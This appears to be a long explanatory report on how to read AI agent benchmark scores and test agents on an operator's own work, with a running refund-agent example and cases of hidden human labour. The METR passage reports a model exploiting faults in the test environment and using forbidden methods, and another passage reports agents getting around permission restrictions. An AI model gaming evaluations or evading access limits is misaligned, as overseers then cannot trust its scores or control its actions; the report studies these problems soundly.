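OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Researchers working with AI investigators judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the full set. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%.

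The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% over eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, because sound tasks make up only 70% of the set. Some broken tasks have tests that check so little that an incomplete fix passes. In others, a model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

OpenAI has an interest in explaining away its models' failures, but Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, gave up on SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI did. It removed the benchmark from its coding index in mid-June, The Decoder reported.

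### The budget of time and attempts

OpenAI's announcement of Astra shows how a score can rise with the number of attempts. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 55.9% to 68.7%. A task counts as solved within four attempts if any of them succeeds. This is a reasonable measure when somebody can recognise the right answer and discard the others. It doesn't suit the refund agent, because if its first attempt refunds $164 for a $64 kettle, the money has already gone to the customer.

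The time and money spent on a run also affect the score, though less predictably. In the Standard harness, Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at max. However, the low-effort run scored lower than the run with no reasoning effort, and the max-effort run cost the least of the six.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, tests agents on 108 desktop tasks, such as filing an expense claim from scattered receipts and bank records. The tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. GPT-5.5 completed around 14% of them whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. Claude Opus 4.8 reached the highest completion rate in the study, 20.6%, at about $72 a task. In the same comparison, GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% at about $25 a task, so a reader given only the scores would not know that one model cost nearly three times as much to run as the other.

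### The grading rule

That 20.6% for Opus 4.8 has a twin. Each OSWorld 2.0 task has an average of 27 checkpoints, and the same runs score 54.8% if the agent earns partial credit for the checkpoints it meets. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper that uses the benchmark, writes out the two rules. With N tasks and a score *s* between 0 and 1 for each task:

partial = 100 × (sum of all *s*) ÷ N

binary = 100 × (number of tasks with *s* = 1) ÷ N

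Suppose a refund agent has four checkpoints per case: find the order, apply the policy, pay the right amount and inform the customer. If it always pays the wrong amount but gets everything else right, its partial score is 75% and its binary score is 0%. Partial credit helps developers distinguish an agent that did nothing from one that failed a single checkpoint. The binary score is more useful to a shop using the agent, because every refund it paid would be wrong.

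The 72.6% on the vendor's slide is a partial score. The nearest comparable figure is 54.8%, not the 20.6%, which would suggest that Astra does more than three times as well as Opus 4.8. Even the 54.8% comes from a different test, since XLANG Lab used the June version and all 108 tasks, while OpenAI used the August version and only the tasks that run without internet access. *RSIAgent* counts 82 of those. OpenAI's table states the version, the subset and the partial scoring, but a sales slide could easily omit all three.

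Graders also make mistakes. Dong and colleagues re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models judged every run, and people reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. The benchmark's verdict was wrong in 15.3% of the runs. In 10.7% the agent had done the task, and in 4.7% the task was impossible, for example because a search engine required proof that the visitor was human. The sample contained no runs marked as successes, so the study doesn't show how often graders pass bad work, which is the worse error for a buyer.

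The rates differed considerably between benchmarks. WebArena, which checks answers partly by matching text, wrongly failed five of 23 runs. WorkArena, which checks records in business software, much as the shop would check its payments, had no wrong verdicts in 24 runs. The sample is small, but the result modestly supports grading an agent by the records it leaves behind.

Cheating creates a harder problem for whoever sets the grading rule. METR, a nonprofit research group, measures agents by their "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent has a 50% chance of completing, not how long the agent can run (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task forbade. METR detected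 this more often than with any other public model it had evaluated in the same harness.

METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gives Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement, partly because only five of the 228 tasks in its suite take a person 16 hours or longer, as The Decoder noted, so a few disputed attempts on long tasks can change the estimate greatly. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report, though METR writes that the review changed none of its conclusions.

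An operator that grades its own agent also has to decide which outcomes count as successes. If an employee refuses a $64 payment and the agent gives the customer $64 in store credit instead, the case is closed and the customer is content. The operator should decide before the test whether to count that as a success.

### Whether work that passes is good enough to use

A fix can pass every test and still be one nobody would use. In a study published in March, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written fixes for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's twelve projects and did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix. The fixes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

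Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also showed them 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years ago, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted scores 50%. After this adjustment, roughly half of the fixes that had passed the tests were still not good enough to merge, and the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, compared with about 35 points without the adjustment. Some rejected fixes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

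The five models date from mid-2024 to autumn 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may well do better. Each had only one attempt and, unlike a human contributor, couldn't respond to a reviewer, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. But a buyer who read "60% on SWE-bench" as "handles 60% of our bugs" would have been badly wrong about these models, and could just as easily misread the scores of newer ones.

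METR's maintainers also reviewed rejected fixes for 27 tasks and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a fix in only one. The sample is small, but it fits Epoch AI's low estimate of faulty tests better than the impression left by OpenAI's 59.4% figure.

### The case for using benchmarks anyway

METR states explicitly that it is not advising people to stop comparing models by benchmark, and buyers have good reason to continue. Reading a score is free, whereas a small company could not afford the $26,098 that ARC Prize spent on one of Astra's twelve runs, or the hourly fees that METR paid specialists to review code.

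Scores are also useful for ruling out candidates. *OSWorld 2.0* reports completion rates from 2.8% for Qwen 3.7-Plus to 18.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 when each model could take only one action per step. Disagreements about checkpoints could not plausibly account for a gap that large. Similarly, a buyer can drop a model that confuses loyalty tiers with ID numbers before spending a week on a trial.

The other advantage is that every model is given the same tasks. An impossible task lowers every model's score, so the ranking can be right even when the scores are too low. The ranking is less reliable when models have memorized answers, because one developer may have trained its model on more of the tasks than another. Using the same tasks also does little to show whether a small lead is real. On the OSWorld 2.0 subset that OpenAI used, Astra scored 72.6% and Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%, and any of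 the five factors could account for the 2.4-point difference.

### Reading a score

A buyer can take the vendor's slide apart with six questions, in this order:

1. Who ran the test? OpenAI ran this one on its own model. An outside result is worth more, particularly when the seller's figure is surprising. Strands Agents, which makes a harness, reports 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3, against 30.16% on the official leaderboard. Given what the harness did for Astra, that could be true, but it remains a seller's claim until somebody else repeats it on games that the developers could not practise on.
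2. On which configuration? OpenAI reports each model's best result at any level of reasoning effort. Taking the highest of several results flatters a model slightly, and a customer who chooses a lower level to save money may get noticeably worse work.
3. Is that configuration the one on sale? OpenAI warns that its test set-up may produce slightly different output from ChatGPT. The shop faces a larger difference, because its vendor has put Astra in a harness of its own. The model may have moved on as well. A ranking from late November in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) already includes GPT-6.2 Astra, so a slide with September's score may describe a model that the vendor no longer uses.
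4. How many runs, and on how many tasks? With 82 tasks, luck in the choice of tasks alone can shift a score of 72.6% by up to about ten points either way. Repeated runs show how far the agent's own inconsistency shifts it further.
5. At what cost? OpenAI estimates about 40 minutes per task for Astra, from a simulation. The $72 a task that XLANG Lab reports for Opus 4.8 would be absurd for a refund that takes $4 of staff time (an invented figure). Refunds are much shorter than these tasks and should cost far less, but the vendor ought to give the cost per case for the configuration it sells.
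6. How close are the tasks to the buyer's? OSWorld 2.0 tests work on a desktop screen, including video editing and engineering drawings, while the refund agent calls a handful of tools.

The simulated retailer that Ritchie and colleagues used is a much better match for the refund agent, but it still omits details specific to the shop. In one of its tasks, a customer asked about graphics cards from Vortex Labs. Three models searched for "Vortex Labs", found nothing because the database had "VortexLabs", and reported that the retailer did not carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried searching by product name instead. Whether the refund agent needs that second search depends on how the shop's staff enter names.

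## Testing an agent on the operator's own work

The shop can't learn from a published score whether the refund agent will handle the way its staff enter product names. To find out, the shop has to run the agent on its own cases and compare what the agent did with what it should have done. Many companies with agents in production skip at least part of this. The best evidence on this comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study by researchers at UC Berkeley, Stanford, the University of Illinois, IBM Research and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 valid survey responses between April and November 2025.

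### What teams with deployed agents do

The main analysis uses only the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. Nearly every question was optional, and respondents could decline the second part of the survey, which contained the questions on evaluation. Most of the percentages are therefore based on far fewer than 86 answers.

| Finding | Share | Base |
|---|---|---|
| People check the agent's output | 74% | 31 survey respondents |
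| A language model grades the output | 52% | The same 31 |
| At most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey respondents |
| Uses a ready-made agent framework | 61% | 29 survey respondents |
| No benchmark set of its own | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |
| Fixed workflow | 80% | 20 interviewed teams |
| Built in-house, without a framework | 85% | 20 interviewed teams |

The abstract overstates the first finding. It reports that 74% of teams depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could select several methods and did not rank them. The manual options ranged from expert review to red teaming, in which people try to make the system fail. The 74% could therefore include both a company that occasionally red-teamed its agent and one whose staff read every output.

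The 68% is also weaker evidence of supervision than it looks. The researchers asked how many steps the system can take before it needs input from its user, which they defined as whoever uses the system directly. That person may be a customer. A refund agent that stops after three steps to ask for an order number would fall into the lowest group, even if no employee ever looked at its work.

The paper is inconsistent about how many teams built their agents without a framework. It gives the 17 of 20 that did as a share of "case studies with production deployments", but only 14 of the 20 systems were in production, and the other six were in a final pilot phase. This error matters little, because only three teams used frameworks, so the share among the 14 must lie between 79% and 100%. The survey is harder to reconcile with the interviews, because 61% of its respondents with deployed agents used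 a framework. This may be partly because 15 of the 20 interviewed teams worked at mature companies, which can more easily write their own agent loop.

The researchers recruited interviewees through their own professional networks and at technical events about agents. Survey respondents who had worked on several systems could choose the one they knew best or the one closest to full production. Failed projects are therefore mostly missing, and participants had built the systems they described. Accenture, Amazon, Google, IBM, SAP and other companies that sell AI products or services supported the research with gifts. The results describe how a fairly successful group of builders works, but they can't show what share of all companies works the same way.

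The Decoder's *Corporate AI agents use simple workflows with human oversight* attributes the 75% figure to "surveyed teams", but it refers to 15 of the 20 teams interviewed. The article correctly notes that the study gives no concrete figures on productivity gains.

The interviews are more informative than the percentages. The 15 teams without a benchmark set relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, which send some users to one version and the rest to another. Of the other five, one had experts write a set from scratch, and four built theirs from logs, support tickets and existing test cases. Some teams had spent months collecting and labelling data. One team that sells communication agents said each client's tools and local dialogue differed too much for a common set. These obstacles wouldn't prevent the shop from building a set, because it has one policy, one order database and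 thousands of old refund cases.

### A trial, step by step

A trial of the refund agent might use 200 past cases (an invented figure, like all the shop's numbers below). The shop draws them at random from all those it received over the past year, including cases that customers abandoned or staff escalated. If the vendor or an enthusiastic manager picks them, easy cases will be overrepresented. In its guide for developers, Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. Such tasks are good for finding faults, but they don't show how often the agent will succeed on ordinary work, so the shop should keep them separate from the random sample. It should also keep both sets from the vendor, who could tune the agent to them.

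A random sample contains few rare cases. If foreign orders are 10% of the work, a random sample of 200 orders will include only about 20 of them. The shop can instead draw 100 foreign and 100 domestic orders, provided it then weights the results by each group's share of the work. An agent that handles 95% of the domestic orders and 60% of the foreign orders correctly scores 77.5% on that sample, but its expected rate on the shop's real mix is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%.

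Next, two experienced employees decide independently what should have happened in each case: a payment of $64, a refusal or a handoff. They shouldn't copy what staff did at the time, because some of those decisions were wrong. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts working separately would reach the same verdict. Where the two employees disagree, the refund policy is probably unclear, and the shop has to clarify it or accept either outcome. The set also needs enough cases that call for a refusal, or an agent that pays everybody will score well.

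Public task sets contain broken tasks, and an operator's own set will too. Anthropic advises developers to suspect the task when a strong model fails it in all of many runs. Sometimes the expected answer is too narrow. Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer. An operator may well not want its agent to find loopholes, but it should decide that before grading.

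The shop then needs a baseline showing how often staff reach the right outcome on the same cases under the current process, how many minutes they take and how many cases come back. An agent that gets 90% right is slightly worse than staff who get 93% right, but clearly better than staff who get 80% right. Only 39% of respondents in *Measuring Agents in Production* had compared their agent with a non-agent alternative, and another 26% said they had no meaningful alternative to compare with. Interviewed teams found the comparison hard when the old process was a complicated mix of people, documents and several programs.

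Once the shop has the baseline, it runs the agent on its cases without putting the agent's decisions into effect, which engineers often call shadow mode. Staff still deal with the customers, and the agent's payment orders go to a fake payment service. This tests the agent's decisions much better than its conversation, because if the agent asks for a photograph that the employee never requested, the old record contains no answer. A second language model can play the customer, as in several benchmarks, but simulated customers are probably more patient and coherent than some real ones.

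The agent's and the employees' outcomes are then shuffled together and graded by people who don't know which are which. METR hid authorship from its maintainers in the same way. The agent's prose may reveal which outcomes are its own, so graders should begin with the order, the amount and the policy rule, which look the same whoever chose them.

If the agent does well, the shop gives it a random 5% of live cases, or 500 a month. Staff must not choose the cases, because they would pick ones that suit the agent. The shop decides beforehand what will end the experiment, such as a third overpayment. It also waits about a month before counting successes, because a customer who has gone quiet may still call. Other businesses wait longer. One interviewed team, whose agent handles insurance claims, got feedback only through later financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

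Finally, the shop keeps its cases and runs them again whenever the vendor changes the model or the harness. Anthropic calls this a regression test, a check that the agent still does what it used to do, and expects a pass rate close to 100%. Capability tests contain tasks the agent can't yet do reliably, so their pass rate should start low. Tasks the agent has mastered can move into the regression set. According to Anthropic, teams with such tests can adopt a new model in days, while others face weeks of testing. That is plausible, though Anthropic profits when customers move quickly to new models.

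### How many runs and how many cases

An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs has a 43% chance of completing eight independent runs without a failure (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). For the shop, this is the chance that its next eight customers, arriving at random, all get the right outcome.

Whether the agent would handle the *same* request correctly eight times over is a separate matter. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure for it called pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all *k* independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged across tasks. They developed it at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. The better-known pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, as in OpenAI's SRE-Bench score for four attempts. If the developer runs each task *n* times and *c* of the runs succeed, the estimates are

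pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *c*. Suppose the refund agent handles the kettle case ten times and gets it right in eight. There are 45 ways to pick two of the ten runs. In 28 of them both runs are right, so pass^2 is 62%, and in only one are both wrong, so pass@2 is 98%. A vendor could quote either figure for the same ten runs. Only the first bears on a payment that nobody checks.

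In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer of an online shop or an airline, and the agent has to follow a written policy and use tools to change a database. The retail part has 115 tasks, 15 tools and 1,000 orders. Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that the policy allows only one correct final state. To find ambiguous wording, they ran each retail task more than 40 times and examined the tasks with low success rates. An agent passes if the database ends in the correct state and its messages contain the required information, such as the amount refunded. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a bad run can pass this check, because an agent that returns an item without the customer's consent leaves the same records as one that asked first.

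The best-known result is from 2024 and describes models long since replaced. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single runs on the retail tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. The drop shows that the agent was inconsistent, but 25% is still far above the 2% (0.61⁸) expected if every task had the same chance of success, because the agent solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never. Similarly, an agent that succeeds in 90% of runs has a pass^8 of 43% if every refund case carries a one-in-ten risk of failure, but 90% if it always fails on one case in ten and never on the others.

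Researchers still use pass^k. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents to call tools, reports it on τ-bench, and Rabanser and colleagues chose τ-bench for their reliability study partly because errors can accumulate over its long dialogues. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by the success rate on a single run. A perfectly consistent agent scores 1 on this ratio, and GPT-4o in 2024 would have scored about 0.41. *SEATauBench* also uses corrected versions of the retail and airline tasks, so new scores on them aren't strictly comparable with the old ones.

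Running the agent repeatedly on one case reduces the uncertainty about how it performs on that case, but more cases are needed to reduce the uncertainty about how it performs on the shop's work as a whole. For example, running 20 cases ten times each gives 200 results that still cover only 20 cases.

Suppose the agent handles 18 of 20 cases correctly. The textbook 95% interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), runs from 77% to 103%, which is impossible. Wilson's interval behaves better with small samples:

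(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.9, n = 20 and z = 1.96, it runs from about 70% to 97%. An agent that fails three customers in ten could produce this result, and so could one that fails three in a hundred. Larger trials with the same 90% success rate narrow the range:

| Cases | Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 70% to 97% |
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% |
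| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% |

The formula also shows how uncertain the survey figures above are. If 23 of 31 respondents report human checking, the interval around the 74% runs from 57% to 86%. That interval assumes a random sample, which the survey did not have.

Testing for rare, expensive errors takes the largest samples. If the agent overpays nobody in 200 cases, its true rate of overpayment could still be as high as 1.5%, because an agent with that rate would make no overpayments in 200 cases about 5% of the time (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 10,000 cases a month, 1.5% is 150 overpayments. A trial of practical size can't rule that out, so the shop also needs a limit on the amount the agent can pay.

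When the agent and the staff have handled the same cases, the informative cases are those that only one of them got right. Suppose the staff got 186 of the 200 right and the agent got 180. Both were right in 172 cases, only the staff in 14, only the agent in 8, and neither in 6. A fair coin tossed 22 times would produce a split at least as uneven as 14 to 8 about 29% of the time, so this trial is only weak evidence that the shop's staff are more accurate. The 14 cases that only the staff got right are still worth reading closely.

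### Checking a model that grades

Grading 200 cases by hand is manageable, but grading 500 live ones every month gets expensive, so developers often use a language model as the grader, with written criteria for a good result. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, every interviewed team that did this also used human reviewers. Some teams had the model attach a confidence score to each response, then sent low-scoring responses to experts and had people check a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The random sample is needed to catch cases where the model is confident but wrong.

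A grading model is itself a product with an error rate, and the shop can measure it against the verdicts of its two experienced employees. In this invented example, they and the model grade the same 200 outcomes separately:

| Experts' verdict | Model passes it | Model fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Right (180) | 176 | 4 |
| Wrong (20) | 8 | 12 |

The grading model agrees with the experts in 188 of 200 cases, or 94%, but a model that passed everything would agree in 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which here is 83.6%. Kappa is (94 − 83.6) ÷ (100 − 83.6), or 0.63, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and a model that passes everything scores 0. Researchers usually describe a value like this as "substantial" agreement. For the shop, the important figure is that the grading model still passed eight of the 20 wrong outcomes.

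Twenty wrong outcomes are also too few to measure precisely how often the grading model catches errors. If it catches 12 of them, the Wilson interval for its catch rate runs from 39% to 78%. The shop can create more wrong outcomes by changing an amount or a date in correct cases, as in a seeded test of human reviewers. It should repeat the comparison whenever the grading model or its instructions change. Anthropic also recommends calibrating such models against human experts.

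Ordinary code can check many criteria without a model. Anthropic's guide outlines a test for a support agent that handles a frustrated customer's refund. Code checks whether the refund went through, whether the agent verified the customer's identity and whether the amount stayed within $100, while a language model assesses whether the agent showed empathy and explained the result clearly. This leaves the payment checks to code, because a grading model that reads only the conversation may accept the agent's statement that it has paid $64 even if no refund went through.

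### Felt speed and measured speed

Many companies skip the baseline and ask their staff whether the new tool saves time. The best-known evidence against relying on the answer is a randomised trial that METR ran in the first half of 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers first forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI tools on each task.

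Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had predicted reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively. The developers reported their own times whether or not they could use AI, but they did so task by task, whereas the 20% was an overall impression at the end.

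The slowdown finding is now out of date. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor, which fewer than half had used before, and they knew their projects unusually well. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that their result might not hold for later models or in other settings.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial to update the result, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that with AI, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and new recruits 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do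 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this selection problem worse. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) re-analyses the data and arrives at a speed-up of about 20%, but it deliberately uses assumptions that favour high values and does not offer them as a best guess.

The gap between impressions and measurements may well persist even though the tools have improved. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own employees, who know the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group. METR could check public results for two of the seven people with the most extreme claims, and was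 confident that both had overstated the gain. The respondents were a convenience sample, and nobody measured their actual speed.

Refund cases are shorter and more uniform than programming tasks, so none of these percentages carries over to the shop, but the same design problems apply. The shop should record the baseline before staff depend on the agent, because later they may resist working without it, as METR's developers did. It should take handling times from its ticket system rather than from staff estimates. Some of those developers struggled to report their hours because they worked on something else while the agent was busy, and an employee who answers email between approval requests will have the same difficulty.

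### From a good result to a release

Suppose the agent passes, with 97% of outcomes right against 93% for staff. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) argues that this would still not justify a release, because a test measures only how the agent behaves. A release also depends on whether someone is responsible for the agent, monitors it, can roll it back and can show that it complies with the law. At 97%, the shop would still have about 300 wrong outcomes a month among 10,000 cases. Their cost depends on whether anyone notices them, how quickly the shop can stop the agent and whether it can recover the money. The trial measured none of these.

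Bousetouane turns the argument into a score by rating the agent's behaviour, the quality of its instructions and other context, its compliance and its governance from 0 to 100 and taking the geometric mean. One low rating lowers a geometric mean more than an ordinary average. With ratings of 95, 90, 90 and 30, the ordinary average is 76 and the geometric mean is 69. Since 69 may still look respectable for an agent with weak governance, he adds hard blocks. A prohibited use, a critical safety failure or missing compliance evidence caps the total below the threshold for release, whatever the other ratings.

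The hard blocks are more persuasive than the score, because no level of accuracy makes up for having no way to stop the agent. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, whose testing software calculates the score. He validated it by checking whether low scores went with more failures on test cases from that same software, which doesn't show that it predicts losses in a real business. A company can also collect the paperwork for a high governance rating without anyone being ready to act on it.

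The teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* mostly handled the gap between test and release by limiting the damage an agent could do. Six of the 20 teams gave their agents read-only access. For example, one agent drafts a diagnosis of a system failure, and an engineer decides what to do about it. Three teams ran their agents in sandboxes, and one put a layer of software between the agent and the live systems. Another gave the agent the same access rights as its user, but reported that agents could get around these restrictions when permissions conflicted. The equivalent for the shop would be to let the agent prepare every refund but pay only those under $50. The 97% would then be sufficient for this narrower job.

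### When a full trial costs too much

Testing an agent on the operator's own work is expensive. Becker and colleagues state that their 143 hours of labelled screen recordings made up 29% of the developers' working time. That implies about 490 hours in total, or roughly $74,000 at $150 an hour, excluding the cost of analysing the data. METR calls randomised trials very expensive and expects the cost to rise, because doing tasks without AI takes increasingly more effort than doing them with it.

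The shop's trial is far cheaper. If two employees each spend six minutes per case on 200 cases and graders need another 20 hours, the labor comes to 60 hours, or $2,400 at $40 an hour. Paying an engineer $8,000 to build the fake payment service brings the total to $10,400. That is about 7% of the $144,000 that the shop would pay for installation, so skipping the trial would be careless. But the objection is right for an agent that sorts suppliers' emails into folders and saves $300 a month, because it would need almost three years to earn back the cost of the same trial.

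A small test can still be useful, because it is better at rejecting agents than at approving them. If the email agent sorts only 12 of 20 messages correctly, an afternoon's test has given an interval of 39% to 78%, which rules out the 90% that its vendor promised. If it sorts 18 correctly, the buyer can start using it, correcting misfiled messages and counting them for the first month. Such a trial works when mistakes are visible, do little harm and are easy to reverse. An email agent that can also delete or forward messages doesn't meet those conditions, and the buyer can check its list of tools for those abilities before running any test.

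## People doing work that is credited to the agent

A trial shows how many refund cases were handled correctly, but not whether the agent handled them alone. If the vendor employs people who fix the agent's mistakes, the shop's 200 test cases measure the combined work of the agent and those people. The shop may be satisfied with the result without realizing that it is buying human work as well as software.

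In the kettle case, a contractor working for the vendor could step in at several points. If the agent can't find the order because the customer mistyped its number, the contractor could find it and request the refund. If the agent proposes a refund of $164, the contractor could change it to $64 before anybody at the shop sees it. The contractor could also answer under the agent's name from the first message. In each case, the customer gets $64 and much the same reply, and the shop's payment records look identical.

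An arrangement like this is a human fallback. It is disclosed if the operator, and the people whose data the contractors see, know beforehand that a person may do the work, and concealed if they believe software does it. Concealment can go further than agent washing, because the software may have done none of the work.

### Muse, Duplex and Perplexity's shopping agent

In September 2026 Meta gave its personal agent, Muse, the ability to phone US businesses, for example to book a haircut. According to internal posts reported for Reuters by Paul (2026) in *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, Meta turned on a "human concierge" for half of its employees shortly afterwards. This let Muse hand a request to a trained contractor, who made and completed the call.

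The posts suggest why Meta wanted people to make the calls. One employee had asked Muse to call his insurance company, which kept hanging up when it heard an AI. A vice president in Meta's Superintelligence Labs wrote that, in some tests, human callers could raise the success rate to between 95% and 98%, from a "lower percentage" for AI calls. Paul doesn't give the success rate for AI calls, the number of calls or a definition of success, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

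Employees objected mainly on privacy grounds. One wrote that Meta was "one bug away from unnecessary information being leaked to human callers". Another reported that, according to the transcript, a contractor had made a racist reference while negotiating the employee's internet bill. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, quotes a post about a tester who had shared information assuming that only an AI would handle it, and learned only after the call that a person had made it. Meta assured staff that the contractors had received a lot of training in data safety, but an employee replied that training is not a security mechanism.

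The vice president conceded that starting without proper disclosures "was a miss" and said that Meta had "rolled back this feature" for now. A Meta spokesperson told Reuters that employees' response had been "overwhelmingly positive", and that Meta would release the feature only when it was ready and "with the proper disclosures". Meta had partly disclosed the test by announcing the human callers in a post to staff and offering an opt-out, but that didn't help a tester who had missed the post. In November Meta opened Muse's calling feature to paying subscribers (Bell, 2026, *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf*). Under Meta's promise, subscribers should see a notice if contractors place any of those calls.

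Google disclosed more about Duplex, its earlier system for booking tables and appointments by phone. In 2019 it told the New York Times that a person started roughly a quarter of the calls. Shivam recounts in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous* that 15% of the calls the AI started needed a person to intervene. People therefore took part in about 36% of all calls (25% + 0.15 × 75%).

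Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, acknowledged that people helped its shopping agent. When TechCrunch asked the agent to buy toothpaste after its launch in November 2024, the first attempt failed after three hours because the product was out of stock, and the second took eight hours. A spokesperson spoke of "human oversight providing occasional support", but the company did not disclose how often people stepped in or what they did.

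### The cases against Nate and Presto Automation

US authorities have pursued two companies over human labour that they say investors did not know about. In one case the allegations have not yet been tried in court, and the other ended in a settlement with findings by the regulator.

Nate sold a shopping app, promising that it would complete a purchase on any retail website after a single tap. Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that the app could "transact online without human intervention". In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that the true automation rate was "effectively zero" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand. Saniger allegedly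 restricted access to the dashboard showing the rate and told employees that the data was a trade secret.

A parallel civil complaint from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2025) describes how an investor's checks failed. Before investing $4 million, the investor had an employee successfully buy something through the app. The employee also asked how often a person had to get involved. Saniger answered that success ranged "from 93% to 97%", but the SEC alleges that people were completing virtually every order at the time. It also alleges that he kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could complete their orders promptly.

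According to the complaint, the app began completing a significant portion of transactions without manual work in the autumn of 2021, using simple bots that could handle only the websites they had been trained on. Engadget's *Tech founder charged with fraud for 'AI'* cites press reporting from 2022 in which unnamed sources put the manual share during 2021 at between 60% and 100%, which fits the complaint's timeline.

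Saniger pleaded not guilty, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (December 2025), and a court released him on a $250,000 bond. In June 2026 the law firm Quinn Emanuel described both cases as in their early stages, with a status conference in the criminal case due on 5 November. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) calls the matter the first about AI disclosures to proceed toward trial instead of a settlement.

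Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system that takes orders at restaurant drive-throughs. In January 2025 the SEC (2025) announced that it had settled charges against the company for false and misleading statements about the product. The SEC made its findings in an administrative order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), so they have more standing than the allegations against Saniger, but they have not been tested at trial either.

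Presto had claimed that the product eliminated human order taking. Cooley PubCo's *SEC charges AI washing* (2025) quotes the SEC's order on the versions that ran on Presto's own technology. The first needed human agents "in all instances", including to enter the customer's order. A more advanced pilot version needed an agent to enter about 70% of orders between June and December 2023. The agents worked mainly in the Philippines and India, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Ropes & Gray's *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration* (2025) explains that the SEC ordered Presto to cease and desist but imposed no civil penalty, citing the company's financial condition and cooperation.

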